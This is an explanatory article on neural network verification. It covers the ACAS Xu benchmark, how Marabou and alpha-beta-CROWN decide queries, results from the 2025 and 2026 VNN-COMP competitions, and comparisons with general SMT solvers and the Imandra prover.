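# Theorem provers and dedicated solvers for neural network verification: what each can express, how far each scales, how far each can be trusted

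## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and which tools do it?

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody has tried. Testing cannot prove this because it checks only a sample of the inputs. Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how programs behave. It is needed because engineers want to put networks into aircraft, cars and medical devices, and a network that does well on test data can still give a wrong output after a tiny change to its input.

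Two families of software are used to prove properties of neural networks. A dedicated verifier, such as Marabou, takes a network and a property and tries to determine automatically whether the property holds. A general-purpose prover, such as Imandra, Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), handles statements about anything a person can define in its logic, including a neural network.

### Networks and queries

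A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function a to every entry of the result:

L(x) = a(Wx + b)

A network with n layers is the composition N(x) = Lₙ(…L₂(L₁(x))…). Training sets the weights W and biases b, which verification then treats as constants.

The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). When its input is positive, a ReLU is active and returns the input unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network a linear function, which standard methods handle easily, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known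 method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

A verifier takes a query, which consists of a network N, a condition P that describes the allowed inputs, and a condition Q that describes bad outputs. It checks whether some x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). If such an x exists, the answer is SAT, for "satisfiable", and x is a counterexample to the property. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT. Because the query describes a failure, UNSAT means that the property holds. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac et al.) uses queries in which P gives a lower and an upper bound for each input and Q is a linear condition on the outputs.

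One example is a toy network from the *Reluplex* paper with one input, two hidden ReLUs and one output. It computes N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. If we ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1, the answer is SAT, because x = 0.5 does, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once. Whether any input can produce an output below 0 is a different kind of query. The answer is UNSAT, because the output is a sum of two numbers that are never negative, and confirming it requires an argument like this one because no number of runs would be enough.

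A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query of its class. The toy network shows how a verifier can be sound but incomplete. Let x range from −1 to 1 and call any output above 1.5 bad. The true output never exceeds 1. Suppose the verifier uses bound propagation, computing layer by layer a range that is sure to contain each neuron's value. It bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1, and therefore the output between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide, because it ignores the fact that the two ReLUs cannot both be 1 at once, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". Splitting into cases fixes this, because the second ReLU is 0 for positive x and the first is 0 for the remaining x, so the upper bound drops to 1 in both cases. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive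 Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), bound-propagation tools gave up completeness to handle larger networks, and recent variants regain it by splitting into cases.

Soundness and completeness are properties of a method, and a program that implements the method may lack them. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete, but noted in the same paper that their implementation does not guarantee soundness because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

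### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Most comparisons between tools go back to one set of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks, which take up less than 3 MB.

In the system Katz and colleagues describe, seven quantities represent an encounter between the aircraft and an intruder. Two of them, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values) and the previous advisory (five), determine which of 45 networks is used. The other five are that network's inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to it, its heading ψ, the aircraft's own speed v_own and the intruder's speed v_int. The network returns a score for each of five advisories: clear-of-conflict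 (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, contrary to the usual convention. Each network is fully connected and has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

The benchmark comes with ten properties. Property 1 requires that when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, the score for clear-of-conflict stays at or below a fixed threshold:

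ρ ≥ 55947.691 and v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ score of clear-of-conflict ≤ 1500

The units are feet and feet per second, so the intruder is at least 17 km away and flies at no more than 18 metres per second, while the aircraft flies at 349 metres per second or more. The two angles may take any value. To turn the property into a query, we keep the three input conditions and negate the conclusion: is there an encounter that meets these conditions and has a score above 1500? Property 1 applies to all 45 networks, so it yields 45 queries. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to one network. Property 5, for instance, requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaches from the left.

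A SAT answer proves that the property as written is false, but a person must judge whether the network or the property needs correcting. Two results from Katz and colleagues illustrate this. For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table, a real defect that called for retraining. Property 2 (under the conditions of property 1, clear-of-conflict never gets the worst score) failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues considered the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

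The benchmark has stayed in use longer than the tool that introduced it. It is part of the problem set of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for dedicated verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on the competition's sixth edition. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* still works through the benchmark's properties for a 2026 software release.

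### Robustness, reachability and structure

Few applications have requirements as specific as those of ACAS Xu. For example, nobody can write down inequalities that define a picture of a cat. Researchers therefore often check local robustness instead, which requires the network to give every input within a distance ε of a given input x the same class as x.

for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ class of N(x′) = class of N(x)

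‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so x′ ranges over a box centred at x. A user can check the property with one query per rival class, asking whether any point in the box gives the rival a score at least as good as that of x's own class. If every answer is UNSAT, the network is robust at x. The user can repeat the test with different values of ε to narrow down the size of the largest safe box. Katz and colleagues tried five points on an ACAS Xu network, and at one of them the largest safe ε lay between 0.025 and 0.05.

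The formula doesn't require the network to classify x correctly, and it covers only the neighbourhood of x. A global version compares the outputs for every pair of nearby inputs. It requires two copies of the network and has no small box to confine the search, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks. Other local definitions exist, including one that limits how much the scores may change and ignores the class. Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *CheckINN*, tested four definitions on one small image classifier and found that some held and others failed around the same picture, so a claim that a network "is robust" means little without the formula.

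*CheckINN*, a library for reasoning about networks in Imandra, distinguishes reachability properties from structural properties. A reachability property concerns one given network and requires that inputs in one set lead to outputs in another. Property 1 of ACAS Xu and local robustness are examples. A structural property concerns every network of a certain form. The example in *CheckINN* is monotonicity: in any fully connected network whose weights and biases are all positive, raising the (positive) inputs never lowers an output. No query can express this, because a query contains one network with specific weights and biases, and the property covers infinitely many networks of every depth and width. The usual way to prove it is induction over the layers. However, trained networks nearly always contain negative weights, so this theorem rarely applies to them, and Desmartin and colleagues admit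 that useful structural properties are hard to find.

### What a person must supply to each kind of tool

Dedicated verifiers require the least work from the user. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists α,β-CROWN, ERAN, NNV, nnenum and VeriNet, among others, in addition to Marabou itself. A Marabou user supplies a network file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and a property written in either the standard VNN-LIB format or Python, but no hints or proof. Five lines of Python are enough to ask whether a network's first output can be at most half its second when the first input is at least 0.1.

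General SMT solvers, such as Z3 and CVC4, decide logical formulas that contain arithmetic. They have no built-in support for neural networks, so the user or a script must first translate the network into formulas. Every neuron becomes a linear equation and a clause for its ReLU, which sets y to x if x is at least 0 and to 0 otherwise. An ACAS Xu network needs 300 such clauses. Once the translation is done, the solver runs without help from the user.

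The next group is automated provers that can do induction. Robert Boyer and J Moore built the first of these in the 1970s, and *The Boyer-Moore Waterfall Model Revisited* (Papapanagiotou, 2018) traces the line from there through Nqthm to today's ACL2. Imandra is a newer, related prover, which *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues, 2020) places between SMT solvers, ACL2 and interactive provers. The user writes the network as a program in a subset of the programming language OCaml and states a theorem about it. Imandra then sends the theorem through a "waterfall", a fixed sequence of simplifications and heuristics. It tries induction on any goals that remain, then starts the sequence again. When the search gets stuck, the user inspects the unsolved goals and adds a lemma. Desmartin and colleagues needed two such lemmas to prove monotonicity.

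Interactive theorem provers, such as Isabelle, Rocq, Agda and Lean, require the most work from the user. The user defines the network and the mathematics it relies on, states the theorem, and guides the proof with commands called tactics, each of which finishes a goal or breaks it into simpler ones. Automation helps with the steps, but the user plans the proof. Much of the work goes into building libraries. Daggitt and colleagues had to write one for tensors (multi-dimensional arrays) before they could state specifications of networks in Rocq. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for Lean in the style of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, so that the network a user runs and the network in the theorem have a single definition.

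In return for this labour, some of these systems give the user a proof kernel, which *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) defines as the part of the program that implements the rules of inference and is the only part that can create theorems. The idea comes from Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s. According to *QED at Large* (2020), Milner made "theorem" a protected data type whose starting values are axioms and whose new values can come only from inference rules. The programming language's type checker rejects any code that tries to make a theorem in another way. Even elaborate tactics must go through the kernel, so a bug in one can make a proof fail but, as *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) explains for Isabelle, cannot produce a false theorem. Lean and Rocq also have a small trusted kernel, as *ProofSketcher* (2026) notes.

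In ACL2 and Imandra, which belong to the Boyer-Moore family, the waterfall itself establishes the theorem. No small separate program has to approve each step, so users must trust the simplifier and all the decision procedures. The heuristics don't require this design, since Papapanagiotou rebuilt the waterfall inside HOL Light, a prover with a kernel like Milner's.

### Three questions that evidence can answer

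Which of these tools is "better" has no general answer, but three narrower questions do.

For each tool, we ask whether a user can state the property in it and whether anyone has proved the property there. According to Daggitt and colleagues, most dedicated verifiers accept only ranges or linear constraints, though a few recent ones accept polynomials. Users of interactive provers can usually state the property, so for those tools we count only a finished proof as evidence that the property can be verified.

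The test of a verification tool is whether it returns SAT or UNSAT for a given network and property within a given time limit. The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of the result, because the difficulty also depends on the property. On one ACAS Xu network, around a single point, Reluplex needed 14,560 seconds to prove robustness for ε = 0.1 and 6 seconds for ε = 0.01. A fair comparison of tools therefore uses the same property as well as the same network.

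How far a verification result can be trusted depends on which programs and assumptions must be correct for it to hold, and on whether any of them has been found in error. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues point to bugs and rounding errors even in complete verifiers. A theorem prover's kernel guards against false proofs, but not against a mismatch between the network in the theorem and the one in use. George and colleagues give the example of an exported network with the wrong padding convention (the rule for filling in the edges of an image), whose certificate can be valid and still describe the wrong computation.

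## How does Marabou decide a query, and where do dedicated verifiers stop scaling?

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex and still works on the same principle. It turns the query into equations and inequalities, solves the linear part, and splits the rest into cases. Wu and colleagues describe how version 2.0 carries out each step.

### Equations, bounds and case splits

Each ReLU gets two variables, z for its input and a for its output. The weights become linear equations that express each z in terms of the previous layer's outputs, as in the translation for a general SMT solver.

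Every variable also has a lower and an upper bound, l ≤ z ≤ u. The query's conditions on inputs and outputs add further bounds and linear inequalities. The only nonlinear constraints are those of the form a = ReLU(z), one for each ReLU.

Without these constraints, the query is a linear program, and the simplex method decides whether any assignment satisfies all the equations and bounds. It keeps a table that expresses certain variables, called basic variables, as linear combinations of the others. It gives the others values inside their bounds and computes the basic variables from the table. When a basic variable falls outside its bounds, simplex performs a pivot, shifting another variable in the same row to bring it back and swapping the roles of the two. Pivoting stops when every variable lies inside its bounds, or when some row shows that this is impossible because its basic variable stays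 out of bounds even when all the others in the row take their most favourable values.

If the linear program has no solution, the answer is UNSAT, because adding the ReLU constraints can only remove solutions. If it has a solution, that solution may still violate some ReLU constraints, for instance with z = 0 and a = ½. Reluplex repaired such violations one at a time. Marabou now uses a procedure called DeepSoI by default, which tries to reduce the sum of all the violations to 0. Since a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z already hold, a natural measure of one ReLU's violation is the smaller of a and a − z, which is 0 exactly when a = ReLU(z). Wu and colleagues state that this partly random search provably converges to a satisfying assignment if there is one, and that it consistently outperforms the older procedure in practice.

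When the search gets stuck, Marabou picks the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total violation and splits the problem in two, with that ReLU active (a = z) in one and inactive (a = 0) in the other. Adding an equation for each case would force simplex to rebuild its table, so Marabou 2.0 introduces an extra variable s = a − z, which can never be negative, before the search begins. The active case is then s ≤ 0 and the inactive case a ≤ 0, so each split changes only a bound. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

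Repeated splits produce a tree with up to 2ⁿ leaves for n undecided ReLUs. The solver must close every branch to answer UNSAT, but it can answer SAT as soon as it finds one satisfying assignment. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could visit that many leaves, so Marabou has to avoid creating most of them. If both bounds of z have the same sign, the ReLU is already decided, and Marabou replaces it with a linear equation before the search. At every node, it also recomputes the bounds of the whole network using the latest split. The new bounds may decide further ReLUs or show immediately that the branch contains no counterexample.

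### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₂ − x₁

y = ReLU(z₁) + 2·ReLU(z₂)

The property is that y stays below 4, so the query asks whether y can be 4 or more.

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation, so we try it first. It gives z₁ between 0 and 3 and z₂ between −1 and 1, so y is at most 3 + 2·1 = 5. This bound is too high to prove anything. As in the absolute-value network, it combines two maxima that can't occur together, since z₁ = 3 needs x₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1 needs x₁ = 0.

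The intervals do show that z₁ is never negative. The first ReLU is therefore always active and only the second remains undecided. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z₂) lies on or below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which means ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this line for the ReLU gives

y ≤ z₁ + z₂ + 1 = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 ≤ 4.

The bound is much better because it keeps track of x₁, but it still doesn't rule out y = 4. The linear program has only one candidate left, x₁ = x₂ = 1. At that point z₂ is 0, so the ReLU's true output is 0, but the line allows ½. The solver has no other assignment that would reduce this violation, so it has to split on z₂.

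- If z₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU is inactive and y = 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, it is active and y = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2(x₂ − x₁) = 3x₂ ≤ 3.

Neither branch allows y to reach 4, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. The tree has two leaves, although two ReLUs have four combinations of states. Splitting alone does not close the second branch, because the intervals there still allow y = 5. That branch closes only because x₁ cancels out when y is written in terms of the inputs.

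### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues' proof that the problem is NP-complete relies on ReLU networks being able to encode logic. 3-SAT is the classic NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". One benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, turns random 3-SAT formulas with v variables and c clauses into networks with a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons.

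The following encoding has exactly that size. Each input lies between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The clause above fails only when p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0, and ReLU(q − p − r) is 1 in that case and 0 for all other combinations of zeros and ones. The first output is 1 minus the sum of one such term per clause, so for inputs of 0 and 1 it equals 1 exactly when no clause fails. To rule out fractional inputs, the query also requires the second output to be at most 0. That output is the sum of ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over all variables p, and each of these expressions is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. A counterexample to the network property is then a solution of the formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

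A worst-case theorem can't be used to predict how long a given trained network will take, and even networks built from 3-SAT formulas can be manageable. In the competition, four tools solved all 100 such networks in the benchmark, with up to 100 variables and about 100 seconds per query. Unsatisfiable cases can be much harder than satisfiable ones. NNV and n2v found the counterexample in all 50 satisfiable cases but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable ones.

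The theorem also does not limit a verifier that may answer "unknown". Interval arithmetic takes little more time than running the network and works for networks of any size, but its bounds are often useless. In practice, how far a tool scales depends on how many splits it needs before its bounds become good enough, and how much computation each split takes.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

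α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool in recent competitions, uses the straight-line idea from the example for entire networks. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then the ReLU lies between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is the (z + 1)/2 used above. To find an upper bound on an output, the tool works backwards from that output. It replaces each undecided ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the previous layer's equations and repeats these steps until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs, which is largest over a box when each input is at its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and at its lower limit if not. The tool calculates l and u for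 the inner neurons the same way, starting from those neurons.

The Greek letters in the tool's name refer to two refinements. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. β-CROWN also uses the case splits. In a branch where z ≥ 0, adding β·z to an upper bound for some β ≥ 0 leaves the bound valid, because the added term cannot be negative there. The tool can therefore optimise β as well.

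If the bound proves the property, the tool stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either on a ReLU or by dividing the range of an input, and computes a new bound for each part. It discards every part whose bound proves the property and splits the others again. This method is called branch and bound. Marabou searches the same kind of tree but does different work at each node. It uses a linear program to look for an assignment, while α,β-CROWN uses a bound that may be looser but takes far less computation.

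This difference explains why α,β-CROWN runs on a GPU and Marabou runs on processor cores. Backward substitution consists of large matrix multiplications, the same operations used to run and train a network, and α,β-CROWN performs them with PyTorch. Many branches of the tree go through the same sequence of operations with different numbers, so the GPU can process them in one batch. Simplex doesn't suit this kind of batching because each pivot depends on the result of the one before, and two branches soon need different pivots. Marabou instead runs in parallel by giving separate parts of the query to separate cores. By default, it divides the input ranges when the network has at most ten inputs and splits on ReLUs when the network has more.

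Each approach now uses techniques from the other. Marabou computes bounds at every node of its search with CROWN, one of the seven bounding methods it offers, and α,β-CROWN can pass smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Marabou has a similar mode based on the commercial solver Gurobi. NeuralSAT, another competitor, combines bound propagation with clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers that records failed combinations of case splits so that the search doesn't repeat them. Much recent progress comes from closing branches earlier. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team added a method that discards parts of the input region already shown to be safe. The team says in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that this can more than halve both problem size and running time on queries about controller stability.

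### Functions other than ReLU

The first version of Marabou supported only ReLU and the maximum function. Version 2.0 supports over ten types of non-linear constraints. The piecewise-linear ones, such as ReLU and maximum, become linear after finitely many case splits, so Marabou can decide queries about them exactly.

Smooth curves such as the sigmoid never become linear, however often the solver splits. Marabou encloses such a curve between straight lines and searches for a counterexample. If it finds one that the true curve doesn't allow, it adds lines that exclude that point and tries again. Wu and colleagues report that this refinement works only for the sigmoid and the similar function tanh. For other smooth functions, Marabou uses only the initial enclosure. α,β-CROWN supports more functions and architectures, including trigonometric functions, recurrent networks and transformers.

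Marabou's users can also write constraints by hand in Python, so they can verify networks that don't fit the standard file format. One such network is Decima, which schedules jobs on a shared computing cluster and takes a graph as its input. The property to be verified was that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou automatically reconstructed the network's layers, which it needs to compute bounds, from the hand-written constraints. It proved the property for most of the job profiles examined and found violations for some.

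### How far the tools scale

VNN-COMP provides the best evidence on scale because the organisers run every tool themselves, on cloud machines of equal cost. Each query has its own time limit, and a wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a correct one earns. The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants voted for, and 9 extended ones. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List.

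The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 ranked tools, 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 queries, and 6 extended benchmarks containing another 245. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the regular queries, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, a new tool that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. The top eight tools all ran on machines with a GPU. The best result without a GPU was 1,551, by SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits.

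The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the regular benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them. A time limit marked "about" is the benchmark's total time divided by its number of queries.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | drone controller | 275 | 6 | about 30 s | 80 of 80 |
| safeNLP | sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
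| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| TLLVerifyBench | synthetic lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | about 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet-16 | image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classifier | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
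| Traffic signs | binarised image classifier | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| ViT | small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The safeNLP benchmark raises α,β-CROWN's overall share from 91 to 94 per cent. It supplies almost a third of the regular queries, and its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. On the other hand, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude queries that simple bound propagation could prove, so an average query about those networks is easier than the table suggests. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, which may give its tool an advantage, though the seven include ViT, one of its weakest results.

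ACAS Xu no longer separates the leading tools. Its queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 properties, of which 139 hold and 47 fail. α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds for most of them. SuperSimple, which uses optimised CROWN bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 that hold. The remaining 85 give a rough measure of what branch and bound adds on these small networks.

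Marabou was not ranked in either year, so neither edition compared it with the current tools. Its best-documented result is from 2023. Wu and colleagues report that it came second overall that year and scored highest among the tools that ran without a GPU. That ranking predates the newer benchmarks, and nearly all leading tools have since moved to GPUs. PyRAT, for example, came third without a GPU in 2025 and had switched to one by 2026.

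Earlier studies found that no single tool was best everywhere. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter on neural network verification published by Leiden University, concluded that the top algorithms complement each other. In the 2022 competition's category for fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many queries that the other did not. This is less true of the 2026 results, in which α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. A second tool can still help with individual queries. Vibecheck found at least one counterexample that α,β-CROWN missed in the benchmark of certifiably trained networks.

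### What makes a query hard

Network size explains little of the variation in the table. α,β-CROWN solved every query about a network with 138 million parameters but left more than a third of the queries unanswered for transformers about 1,800 times smaller. On LSNC-ReLU, the smallest network in the table, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 queries, while no other tool solved more than nine.

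The number of inputs matters because a tool can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so halving every side of the region gives 2⁵ = 32 smaller boxes, each with much tighter bounds. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, it would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. This is why networks with two inputs remain easy to verify even at 67 million parameters. For image networks, the tool has to split ReLUs unless the query changes only a few pixels. VGGNet-16 has the most inputs in the table, but some of its queries change a single pixel and others change all of them, so a perfect score there doesn't mean that the tools can handle arbitrary changes to a large image.

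Undecided ReLUs are the most direct cause of difficulty, and one benchmark isolates their effect. ReluSplitter rewrites a network as one that computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries in this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks. PyRAT, which had a perfect score on ACAS Xu, solved 94, and NNV solved 57.

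Depth also makes verification harder because errors accumulate from layer to layer. Each straight line that replaces a ReLU allows values the network cannot produce. These extra values widen the ranges in the next layer, which leaves more ReLUs undecided there and makes their lines less accurate. The CIFAR-100 networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, and a fifth of the queries about them were still unresolved after 100 seconds.

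How a network was trained can matter as much as its shape. Certified training keeps a network's bounds tight, so that a verifier can prove more about it. In tests for a new benchmark in 2026, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 robustness queries for each of six image classifiers trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 queries timed out. For networks trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, the rate was 6.6 per cent for the standard network and 14.3 per cent for a wider one. For those trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it was 1.3 per cent for both, even though the region to check was larger.

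Differences in accuracy probably explain this. The networks trained for the larger changes classified about 57 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with about 84 per cent for the others. Training for larger changes seems to produce simpler functions, which are easier to bound but less useful. The networks that engineers would rather deploy therefore take longer to verify. The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen so that 18 were known timeouts, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

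Some operations are hard to verify even in small networks. The traffic-sign networks are binarised, meaning that their activation function outputs the sign of its input. This function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and straight lines approximate the jump poorly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, but no tool proved any property of these networks.

Transformers are difficult for a different reason. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and they apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into weights. Case splits make a ReLU exactly linear, but they can only narrow the ranges of these operations. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark have only two and three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make verification possible. Each colour value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image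 file. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT claimed all 200, but the designers had already removed nearly all queries with counterexamples, so the benchmark gives little evidence of whether the additional 77 claims are correct.

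## What happens when a general-purpose prover gets the same query?

A query about a ReLU network is a formula of linear arithmetic with one if-then-else per ReLU, so any SMT solver can decide it given enough time. But on ACAS Xu, general SMT solvers timed out on most of the queries that Reluplex answered in seconds. Imandra later answered queries about ACAS Xu networks, but only after its users had removed 90 per cent of the weights.

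### Six solvers on ACAS Xu

The first attempts to verify networks with general SMT solvers predate Reluplex. Pulina and Tacchella replaced sigmoid functions with piecewise-linear approximations and passed the result to existing solvers. According to Katz and colleagues, this worked for networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with the SMT solvers CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat, and with Gurobi, on eight queries about two ACAS Xu networks. For each query, a solver had four hours to determine whether a particular output could reach a given constant c.

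| Solver | Queries answered | Time per answered query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 s |

The answer to all eight queries was SAT, so a solver only had to find one suitable input. The comparison doesn't measure how well these programs can prove that no such input exists. Such proofs took Reluplex much longer. It proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks, at an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. CVC4 and Z3 failed on all the easier queries, so they would probably have failed on the proofs as well. The comparison used 2017 versions of the solvers, which may have become faster since.

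Katz and colleagues give two reasons for the SMT solvers' poor results: the solvers have no built-in support for ReLUs, and they calculate with exact fractions. Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic, as Reluplex does, so exact arithmetic can't explain its five timeouts. Judging by its logs, Gurobi timed out whenever it had to split cases and was fast otherwise.

### Why splitting too early is expensive

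An SMT solver combines a SAT engine, which makes true-or-false choices, with an arithmetic solver, usually simplex, which checks whether the resulting linear constraints can all hold. A ReLU with input z and output a, written as an if-then-else, gives the SAT engine a choice between two equations, a = z and a = 0. Until the engine chooses, simplex has neither equation and treats a as a free variable.

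The network in the worked example above computes y = ReLU(z₁) + 2·ReLU(z₂), and the query asks whether y can be 4 or more. Before the solver chooses a case for either ReLU, simplex accepts the query because it can set the first ReLU's output to 4. After the solver chooses the active case for the first ReLU, simplex still accepts the query because it can set the second ReLU's output to 2. Simplex can reject the query only after the solver has chosen a case for both ReLUs, whereas Marabou had to split only on the second.

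In an ACAS Xu network, each output is a weighted sum of the 50 ReLUs in the last hidden layer. If any ReLU with a non-zero weight is undecided, simplex can give it whatever value brings the sum up to c. The output condition therefore can't rule out a branch until the solver has decided all 50, and their inputs depend on the 250 ReLUs in the earlier layers. When an early choice can't lead to a solution, the solver may have to make hundreds of further choices before it detects this. This describes the encoding's worst case, since real SMT solvers infer some bounds, but Katz and colleagues report that the exponential behaviour also appears in practice.

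Reluplex, which repairs violated ReLU constraints one at a time, split on a ReLU only after five such repairs. After it had split on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often decided all the others. For property 1, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, out of 300 ReLUs. The 41 proofs took about 1.5 million splits, or roughly 37,000 per network.

Gurobi's result may owe something to the way Katz and colleagues encoded the problem. They gave each ReLU a variable b that is 1 in the active case and 0 in the inactive case, together with a very large constant M. Two of the resulting constraints are

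a ≤ M·b and a ≤ z + M·(1 − b).

A mixed-integer solver starts by letting b take fractional values. At b = ½, both constraints allow a to be as large as about M/2, so the linear program again barely constrains the ReLU. If we replace M with the neuron's bounds l and u, the constraints become a ≤ u·b and a ≤ z − l·(1 − b). Eliminating b gives a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line that α,β-CROWN uses. The same solver could have started from this much tighter problem, although Gurobi's preprocessing may have recovered part of the difference.

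### Imandra's SAT-based tactic

Desmartin and colleagues tried reachability queries in Imandra with two proof methods. The first was a tactic called blast, which executes a program symbolically, with unknowns in place of the inputs, and passes the resulting formula to a SAT solver. Blast doesn't support real numbers, so they had to quantise the network, replacing its real weights with integers.

The toy test network classified 9 × 9 pixel drawings of faces as happy or sad, using a data set of 144 images. The network had a convolutional layer, a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, and a fully connected layer with one output per class. Desmartin and colleagues chose one happy and one sad picture and checked four definitions of robustness around each, for changes of size at most 1.

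| Definition | Requirement | Happy picture | Sad picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the class stays the same | refuted, 96 s | refuted, 89 s |
| Standard robustness | the outputs change by at most 1 | proved, 107 s | proved, 108 s |
| Lipschitz robustness | the outputs change by at most twice as much as the input | proved, 111 s | proved, 117 s |
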